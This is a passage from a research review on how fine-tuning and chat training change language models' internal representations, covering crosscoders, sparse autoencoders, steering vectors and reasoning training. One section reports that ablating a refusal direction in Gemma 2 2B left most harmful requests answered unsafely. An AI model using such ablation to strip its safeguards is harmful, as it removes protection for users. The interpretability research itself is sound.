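The poor models learned the training examples almost as well as the good ones, and Yang and Park think the poor models did this by reshaping their representations. Models whose weights changed more in fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40). The difference was in the first five layers, which carry the map. In those layers, the good models changed 5 to 15% less than typical ones.

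To test this, the researchers penalised changes in the layer-5 activations during fine-tuning. They measured the changes relative to a recent copy of the model, so the penalty slowed them without preventing them. Many poor models could then no longer learn even the training task, and accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. The models that still learned it tended to be the ones that generalised to both regions. This is good evidence that the poor models had been relying on changes to their maps, although the penalty may also slow useful learning.

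This resembles the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning may also build a separate representation when the model already has a suitable map. Park fine-tuned a seven-task model to add 100 fictional cities in the Atlantic. The model could often use the new cities in the other tasks if the training examples used the angle task, but not if they used the distance task. In the distance case, fine-tuning seems to have stored the cities in activations away from the shared map. A probe trained to read positions from the old cities made errors nearly ten times as large on the new ones when fine-tuning included distances. A model that saw the same cities in pretraining placed them normally.

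### The lottery in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models that includes, for each of two sizes, ten versions that differ only in their random seed. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the data also included questions about the person's country. They then tested the models on the same question about the other 160, which required combining two facts learned separately.

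With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 in the 160-million-parameter models and from 0.30 to 0.54 in the 410-million-parameter ones. When the researchers had the worst of the smaller models copy a better one's activations at layer 10 of 12, the worst model's accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 when they held its activations near their own starting values. In two of the larger models, which have 24 layers, copying layer 20 or 22 gave higher accuracy than this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying behaviour again made little difference.

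Copying earlier layers helped little or not at all, and in some settings it did worse than the control. One of the two larger teachers had scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning, well below the scores of the models that copied it. As in the city experiments, this teacher's representation was useful only when something limited how far fine-tuning could change it. These results confirm that useful differences exist in the late layers of real language models. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation makes it useful, either here or in the city world. In the city world, summary measures of the map's geometry hardly predicted a model's score.

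### What small models can tell us about large ones

All of these experiments start with a representation that the model had already used. In the counting and grammar experiments, pretraining had connected the representation to the output, and fine-tuning suppressed its effect. Removing that suppression may be much easier than connecting a representation to the output for the first time. The model was already using the city maps, so those experiments concern whether a working representation suits a new task. The experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues comes closer to recruitment, because the stored facts had no useful effect in the new format, but the model already used them in the old one. The experiments are good evidence for reuse, suppression and reshaping, but they provide little evidence about quiet directions or about inert ones that never had an effect.

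These experiments also covered only supervised training, mostly of models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Luo and colleagues did test their method on code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, training them to use only one style of indentation or text formatting, but found the two timescales only in some cases. Fine-tuning that teaches something new may also follow a different course. When they replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the model adjusted quickly at first, then relearned that level and those above it in stages, much more slowly.

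The order of events is more likely to carry over to large models than the timing. The argument about steady and random pushes does not depend on model size, so we should expect a behaviour to disappear before the representations behind it there too, as long as the fine-tuning data do not push against those representations. How long the representations last is harder to predict, since it differed between the grammar and French.

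It is less clear whether the random seed matters in large models. Park found that models pretrained on two or three tasks had more similar representations than models pretrained on one, which suggests that broad pretraining might remove the differences between seeds. But Yang and Park's 278 models were all pretrained on all seven tasks, and they still varied sevenfold. The spread in Pythia was also larger at 410 million parameters than at 160 million. Developers rarely pretrain their largest models more than once, so they have no other seeds to compare, and they could not tell from the pretraining loss which kind of model they have.

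## Comparing internal features before and after chat training

Researchers rarely know in advance which features a real language model represents, but they can learn a dictionary of directions in activation space and use it to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Much of this work is on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters.

### Four dictionaries and their biases

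The simplest method is to train an SAE on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model's activations. Because the SAE's dictionary contains only directions from the base model, it can represent changes only as differences in how strongly existing latents activate. A new direction appears as reconstruction error or as an unusual mixture of existing latents, so this method tends to find reuse of base-model features.

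A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. It takes the activations that the two models compute for the same text at the same layer, and gives each latent j a single activation fⱼ but two directions. Leaving out a constant for each model,

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(base) and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(chat).

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent's decoder vector for the base model, dⱼ(base), should shrink to zero, because the latent does not help to reconstruct the base model's activations. But *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) points out that training favors shared latents, which reduce the error in both models while taking up one place in the dictionary, so a chat-only latent has to be unusually important to be included. For example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error more than one that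 reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

We can also train an SAE on the difference h_chat − h_base. The whole dictionary of this "diff-SAE" represents what changed, but the subtraction removes the base model's original activation value. If the activation along some direction rises from 3 to 5, the difference is 2, the same as if it had risen from 0 to 2. We therefore can't tell from the dictionary alone whether a direction became stronger or was absent before.

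Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model and checked which of its latents were present in the base model. This SAE has to represent the whole chat model, including everything that chat training did not change, so it can easily miss an old latent that the chat model uses in new contexts.

### Latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder and compared the lengths of each latent's two directions, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. Some latents had almost no length in the base model, which suggested that fine-tuning had introduced those concepts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), also from Anthropic, found that latents exclusive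 to one model were hard to interpret because they tended to be active on a lot of text and to mix unrelated meanings.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 73,728 latents in their crosscoder, 3,176 appeared to be chat-only, but relatively few of those had a clear meaning. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, a term in the training loss that keeps most latents inactive. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model.

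This penalty can produce a false chat-only latent in two ways. In the first, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that is weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 4 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1.5 to the base model's, on text where the latent's activation is 1. In a simplified loss, training sets each length n to minimise

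(s − n)² + 4n,

where s is the concept's true length in that model and 4 is the strength of the penalty. For the chat model, the minimum is at n = 2. For the base model, it is at n = 0, because any positive n adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at more than a third of the strength.

In the second, latent decoupling, training splits a concept that both models share into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both models represent the concept along the same direction of length 1 with activation α, one shared latent has a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. Two separate latents, each with activation α, reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents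 whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

To check whether a latent is really absent from the base model, they introduced Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's activations f(x) and its chat direction d, and finds the multiple β that best fits a target y(x) over many texts, by minimising

Σ ‖β·f(x)·d − y(x)‖².

They do this for both models and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model. In the shrinkage example, ν is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. Minder and colleagues compute the ratio for two targets y. If y is what the crosscoder's other latents fail to reconstruct, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. If y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, a high ratio indicates decoupling, because other latents supply the same direction.

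They also trained a crosscoder that replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK no longer penalises a short base direction, and splitting a concept now uses two of the available places instead of one.

| Latents in Gemma 2 2B | With the L1 penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
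| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling checks, while most of the 134 passed. Minder and colleagues found the same problems with the L1 penalty in two Llama 3 models and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B.

The count of about 134 features is a poor estimate of how many concepts chat training added, and may be too low, because it depends so much on the dictionary and the threshold. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose lengths differed most in favor of the chat model, and more of these passed than of the original 3,176 at every threshold for ν. On the same pair of models, Dumas and colleagues found many more chat-specific latents with the chat-model SAE and the diff-SAE than with the crosscoder.

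### What the chat-specific latents do

Many of the latents that survived the checks are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another is more active on "When were you scared?" (57) than on "When are people scared?" (16). Several concern refusal, including one for harmful instructions and one for stereotypes. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model along each of these two while asking it how to make cheese. With the harmful-instructions latent, it declined to give instructions, citing safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, it objected to harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then went on to help.

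To test how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents explain, the researchers took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. They used the difference in length to divide the 3,176 BatchTopK latents into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. Near the start of the response, adding the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. The difference in length therefore identifies the latents that matter more to the chat model's output in this crosscoder. In the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, Latent Scaling identified these latents but the difference in length did not.

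The crosscoder closed about 60% of the gap over full responses when using all its latents. Dumas and colleagues closed 88% with the diff-SAE, and still closed 82% after cutting its dictionary to 2,304 latents. The crosscoder evidently misses much of what chat training changed.

Some of the difference may come from the chat format. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed at least as much of the gap as they did with the most chat-specific half of the latents. A base model may have seen few such markers in pretraining, so its activations there could differ even if it has the relevant concepts. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues' base models followed hints in plain text but not in chat format.

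### New directions and old ones in new contexts

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that is now active on different text. Latent Scaling does not help, because it measures the base model's activations only on the text where the latent is active. If the base model has the direction but activates it elsewhere, or almost never, β_base is close to zero, as it would be if the direction did not exist. A chat-specific latent may therefore be either a new direction or one that the base model already had and chat training made active on this text.

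Methods that compare internal features, such as crosscoders and diff-SAEs, could completely miss cases where chat training starts using a direction that was inert in the base model. The base model's activations already vary along such a direction, so a crosscoder classifies it as shared. If chat training only connects the direction to later layers, the activations along it need not change, and a diff-SAE trained at the direction's layer has no difference to learn from. A dictionary can show that a direction existed before fine-tuning, but it can seldom show that the direction was inert, because that requires intervening on the base model.

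The 109 pairs of matching latents are some evidence that chat training reuses directions from the pretrained model. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never active together. The models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but activate them on different text. This is consistent with chat training either activating a direction that was rarely active before or changing how an already active one is used.

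The test that adds latents to the base model's activations cannot show whether the directions were quiet, because it uses the chat model's later layers, which chat training also changed. Dumas and colleagues report a more suggestive experiment, in which they gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions. Early in the replacement, its answer to who had trained it was "ChatGPT by OpenAI", and this changed to Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues presume that the chat model's layers represented that the model was a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers mapped this to the chatbot most familiar from pretraining. If so, the base model's later layers could already use the representation, as we would expect of a quiet direction. But this was an informal observation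 on one model.

### The case for feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that chat training mainly changes when existing features are active. The team trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using ordinary pretraining text. Giving the base models chat text instead raised the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching to the chat models' activations added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, though the Qwen models showed very little increase at either step.

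To test whether the transfer works only because the two models' activations are alike, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens on which the cosine similarity between the activations was below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the base dictionary captured part of what was specific to the chat model. Only 10 to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

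However, good average reconstruction is weak evidence against new directions. Each dictionary has 65,536 latents in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so a mixture of old latents can often approximate a new direction. Missing a direction that matters on only a few prompts also adds little to the average error. The error is at least 30% as large as the difference between the models, so it could include something the base dictionary lacks.

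In a more specific experiment on refusal, Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active each was on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They took the top 64 latents from each ranking and combined each set's directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. Only five latents appeared in both sets. The table shows the results of intervening on the chat model with each combination.

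| Source of the ranking | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without ablation, all the answers to harmful requests were safe. Ablating the combination from the chat model's ranking worked about as well as ablating the refusal direction itself. But the combination's cosine similarity with that direction is 0.51, so it accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length. This is still far more than chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would account for about 3%. These old latents seem to capture much of what controls refusal, but most of the refusal direction lies outside them and could consist of other old latents or something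 new.

The base model received the requests without chat markers, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of latents. Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model, so their results show that these directions control refusal after chat training, but not whether the directions were inactive before it or had no effect even when active. Minder and colleagues do cite earlier work in which base models also refused requests. Steering the base model along the same combination would help distinguish between the two possibilities.

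Two studies of refusal in Gemma 2 2B seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Minder and colleagues found refusal latents specific to the chat model, while Galichin and colleagues built a working refusal direction from base latents. Both results could be correct if chat training makes the model activate several old directions together, which the base model rarely did. A crosscoder would probably represent the combination as one chat-specific latent, while an SAE trained on the base model would represent it as several old ones. Whether the combination counts as a new feature depends partly on how "feature" is defined.

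Base SAEs do not always give clear results either. Dumas and colleagues tried one on the same pair of models, following OpenAI's study of misaligned GPT-4o, and could not interpret the latents that seemed specific to the chat model. They suggest that the chat markers may have interfered, or that the SAE may have been too small or undertrained.

### Why similar activations can hide large changes

High similarity between activations is often taken as a sign that fine-tuning changed little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tested this on Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning a separate copy for each of four tasks. The starting point was already an instruction-tuned chat model, although Chopra calls it the base model. Chopra compared both the activations and the latents of an SAE trained on the starting model. These are the cosine similarities in layer 22 of 26 at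 the end of training:

| Task | Activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A similarity of 0.96 can come mostly from a component that all activations share, so it doesn't show that the parts that depend on the text are similar. Suppose every activation has a constant component of length 10 and a part of length 2 that depends on the text. The vectors (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or 0.96, although the parts that depend on the text are perpendicular. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before it computes its latents, which can remove much of the constant component.

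The SAE figures may in turn exaggerate the change. Each latent is zero below a threshold, so a small movement in the activations can switch it on or off. Chopra takes the fall in latent similarity as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites specific concepts, but a random change of the same size might also lower the similarity considerably. The figures show that the latents can change a lot while the activations stay highly similar, but without a random baseline we can't tell how much of that change is meaningful.

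Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in mostly affecting early layers, because it switched 30 latents in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22. But the method lists ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these totals follow from it flagging three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

### The amount of change and its importance

A small change in activations may affect behaviour more than a large one. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed about 88% of the variance in the two models' activations. Yet when Dumas and colleagues added only the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder had missed, they closed as much of the gap in predictions as when they added the part it had reconstructed.

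Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared change and importance layer by layer. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To measure change, they compared how each attention head distributed its attention before and after training. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the right answer's lead over its competitors would change if one connection between components carried a signal from a corrupted input. With a(x) and a(x′) as the activations on the original and corrupted inputs, and g as the gradient of that lead with respect to the activation, the score is

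|average of g·(a(x) − a(x′))|.

As a check on this approximation, patching the 400 highest-scoring connections lowered performance by 79 to 86%, while patching 400 random connections lowered it by 44 to 67%.

The high-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest scores. The models' internal representations changed most near the final layer, but changes made in earlier layers can accumulate in the residual stream, so training may not have mainly altered the late layers.

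Li and colleagues conclude that how much a component changes is only weakly related to its importance. We would expect this if fine-tuning makes small adjustments to the components that already contributed most to performance. In a related experiment, fine-tuning on one task tended to harm a dissimilar task more when the two relied on the same connections. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. This suggests that fine-tuning had altered components already useful for something else, not just used idle ones.

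The importance scores describe the fine-tuned model, so a component that scores highly may have been just as important before training. To find out what training contributed, a researcher could replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, one component at a time, and see which replacements make the new behaviour disappear.

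## Steering and patching experiments on reasoning and task training

To find out whether fine-tuning connected an inert direction to a behaviour, researchers have to steer the model along that direction before and after training. Ward and colleagues did this for backtracking, in the most direct test of recruitment to date.

### The backtracking direction

They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from it by distillation, which is supervised training on the output of a stronger model (here DeepSeek-R1). The reasoning model often stops, writes "Wait" and tries another approach. Ward and colleagues had it answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then computed

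v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D),

where D covers all the reasoning traces, D₊ covers only the cases where backtracking follows, and MeanAct averages the activations at chosen positions. The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. This suggests that the vector captures something that leads to backtracking, not just the word "Wait".

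They computed the vector twice from the same traces, once with the base model's activations and once with the reasoning model's. Both versions worked best around layer 10 of 32, where their cosine similarity was about 0.74. Adding either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but never had that effect on the base model.

Several other interventions on the reasoning model had weaker effects, including adding the average activation, adding random noise, and scaling up the existing activation. Ward and colleagues also tried vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem, which are the fairest comparisons because they were calculated in the same way from other kinds of sentence. Random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often while its text stayed coherent, and nobody has explained why.

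The researchers also checked whether the vector simply promotes the word "wait". They multiplied it by the matrix that converts final activations into logits (the logit lens). The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably raise the logits of tokens containing "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn it into backtracking. Vectors from the last layers did raise these logits but were worse at steering.

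### How well this supports recruitment

We would expect this result if fine-tuning connected an inert direction, but the two models may differ only in how likely they were to write "Wait" before steering. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "Wait" at the start of a sentence by 20 in both models. A rise from 2% to 29% in the reasoning model would be obvious, but a rise from 0.01% to 0.2% in the base model would probably not show up in a word count. Comparing the change in logits between the two models would help distinguish these explanations.

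The word count is also a rough measure of backtracking. Without steering, 63% of the sentences it flagged were also labelled backtracking by GPT-4o, compared with 48% at the highest steering strength tested. When Ward and colleagues read the flagged sentences themselves, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. Some of the disagreement came from GPT-4o labelling backtracking sentences as something else, such as estimating uncertainty.

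A cosine similarity of 0.74 is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it may seem. Both models read the same text, and fine-tuning often leaves activations similar, so vectors for most properties of that text would probably be similar too. At that similarity, about 45% of each vector's squared length still lies outside the other's direction. The reasoning model wrote the text, so the base model's vector shows that the base model can distinguish these passages when it reads them, but not that it makes the same distinction in its own writing.

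The direction also predicts backtracking poorly. In the reasoning model's traces, it is active in many contexts, sometimes without backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Its frequent activity in the traces fits an inert direction better than a quiet one, but they don't report how active it is when the base model writes its own answers.

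Confidence is one candidate for the underlying concept. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which typically proposed the same answer five to nine times before stopping. A direction computed from the models' reported confidence also changed how likely they were to backtrack after proposing an answer, but a direction computed from backtracking did not change reported confidence. A base model could plausibly represent confidence and use it for something else, but this experiment did not include base models or compare its direction with Ward and colleagues'.

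### Can base models already backtrack?

Ward and colleagues tested only one pair of models. The closest thing to a replication, *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), points to a different conclusion. The pretrained Qwen2.5 model in that study reflected on its own reasoning in only 0.6% of its answers to mathematics problems. When it was given a reasoning model's working up to just before the word "wait", it went on to reflect in 18.6% of cases, while the reasoning model did so almost every time.

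They also computed a self-reflection vector v by subtracting average activations, much as Ward and colleagues had. But instead of adding a fixed amount of v to the activation h, they replaced h with

h + αv(h·v),

which multiplies whatever component h already has along v. If the direction were inactive, this would do nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, MATH-500, from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. This suggests that the direction was already active and already affected the output, so reasoning training could have strengthened it without making a new connection.

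However, Zhu and colleagues report the steered models' accuracy and length but not how often the models reflected, and they did not compare v with random directions. Part of the gain may come from the prompt. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 63.9% accuracy for the same model on the same benchmark without steering.

A base model may also be able to correct itself when prompted. In an example from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters gave a wrong answer about a computer program, then corrected it when the researchers added "Wait," after its reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that the first few tokens of an answer largely determine whether distilled models, including the one Ward and colleagues used, reason straight through or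 backtrack. A stronger test of the backtracking direction would therefore be to steer the base model partway through a trace that the reasoning model had begun.

### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether base models lack reasoning skills or have them but fail to use them at the right times. They trained a very small SAE on each reasoning model's sentences, which sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. They then trained a vector for each category. Adding this vector to the base model's activations made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.

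To solve a problem, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where both predict the same token, the base model continues unaided. Where they differ, the reasoning model's SAE picks a category, and the researchers steer the base model with that category's vector. These are some of the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
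|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, but about 11% for the five whose training included another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds or changes the skills themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation does.

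The choice of vector matters. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. But the reasoning model still determines where to intervene, so the steered model benefits from the reasoning model's ability to detect when the base model is going wrong. The vectors are also optimised, so they can work through pathways that the base model never normally uses.

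The first row of the table shows the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. Steering closed none of the gap on the other two benchmarks either. This could be because the base model cannot turn the backtracking direction into backtracking, or because it lacks other skills the reasoning model has. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites the backtracking direction as a sign that base models inherently have certain reasoning abilities. That claim goes further than the experiment, in which the base model had the direction but did not backtrack.

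There is some independent evidence that reinforcement learning changes when a model backtracks. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) started from a model that already wrote long reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning barely changed the overall frequency of backtracking, but shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the overall frequency from 24.2 to 14.4.

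### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question has led to a debate about what models can do if they are allowed many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

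1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 72% chance of being solved in 128 attempts.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

To see how training can have both effects, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

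A base model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six harder competition problems, excluding one ambiguous case. They also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems that their base models could not.

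A later study, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), increased the number of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts. Its method identifies problems at the edge of each model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model solves, but the teacher's guidance brings in outside information, as distillation does, so the study doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' finding about reinforcement learning alone. That finding comes from training runs available in early 2025, and longer training with better exploration might give different results.

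Neither study can show that an ability was absent. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts would appear unsolved in about 97% of tests with 256 attempts. But if a base model sometimes produces a correct solution, the representations behind that solution already affect its output. Making the solution more common then looks like reweighting, or like activating a quiet direction if the success rate is very low, and is not evidence that training connected an inert direction. The strongest candidate for such a connection, the backtracking direction, comes from a distilled model, and both Venhoff and colleagues and Yue and colleagues find that distillation changes more than reinforcement learning does.

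### Fine-tuning as a constant shift

Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input can replace some fine-tuning. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if it produces the new behaviour, the model already responded to that vector's direction.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options, after which the model could describe itself as risk-seeking. The vectors that the LoRA update added to the activations nearly all lay along one line, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A single vector, either extracted from the update or trained from scratch, often produced the same behaviour as the full update. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extended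 this analysis to models trained to write insecure code and to play a word game.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training finds a general concept the model already represents, such as risk. In another of their tasks, vectors from different training runs had low cosine similarity, but this doesn't rule out a shared concept. If 30% of each vector's length lies along the same effective direction and the rest is unrelated, their cosine similarity is only 0.09.

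Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer and left everything else frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when they trained all the weights. Much of the gain probably came from learning to format answers, because the reward required the answer in a marked box. Venhoff and colleagues measured 46% for the same base model on GSM8K with a different prompt and grading method.

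The broadest study is by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. It covers 18 models, 14 of them already instruction-tuned. When a LoRA update ΔW receives an activation z(x), what it adds can be split into two parts:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW(z(x) − μ),

where μ is the average activation. The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. Across 17 tasks, keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Training one constant vector per layer from scratch gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% with no fine-tuning.

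The constant part is sufficient for most of the improvement but not always necessary. When Gröger and colleagues removed it, the varying part still preserved 61% of the improvement, or as much as 84% when they removed it in a different way. LoRA's change to the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with its constant part, but this is less informative than it looks, because a LoRA update with random weights scored 0.84. Activations have a large component in common, so almost any matrix will push them in similar directions. Better evidence is that LoRA's constant part had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained vectors, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

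Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already has the expertise and that fine-tuning only activates it. The success of a constant shift alone doesn't establish this, as one of their own results shows. Training constant shifts taught models an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words as well as LoRA did, though the models could not have learned either in pretraining. A shift of one vector per layer contains over 100,000 numbers in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, enough to store new information. The researchers argue that the model could already use a table and that the shift supplied its contents. They therefore count an ability as already present only if the shift also works on inputs that were not in the training data.

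Their tests on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, are more convincing because the constant shift sometimes fails. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could teach the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a constant shift could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift worked about as well as LoRA. At the earlier checkpoint, LoRA must have done more than push the activations in a fixed direction. It may have led the model to use a representation of the scripts that it already had but didn't use, or it may have built a new one. Probing and steering that checkpoint could help distinguish these possibilities.

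Other abilities appeared at different times. At 9 billion tokens, a shift raised text classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. Until 105 billion tokens, fine-tuned models did no better on science questions and several other kinds of task than always giving the most common answer would.

These experiments also make the failure to steer the base model into backtracking less conclusive. On nine behaviours, trained vectors produced the intended behaviour 68% of the time, compared with 17% for the best vectors computed from differences in activations, the kind Ward and colleagues used. A vector trained to make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack might succeed where theirs failed. That would suggest the base model has a direction that can cause backtracking but normally doesn't, rather than one that has no effect on its output.

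### Patching the fine-tuned model into the base model

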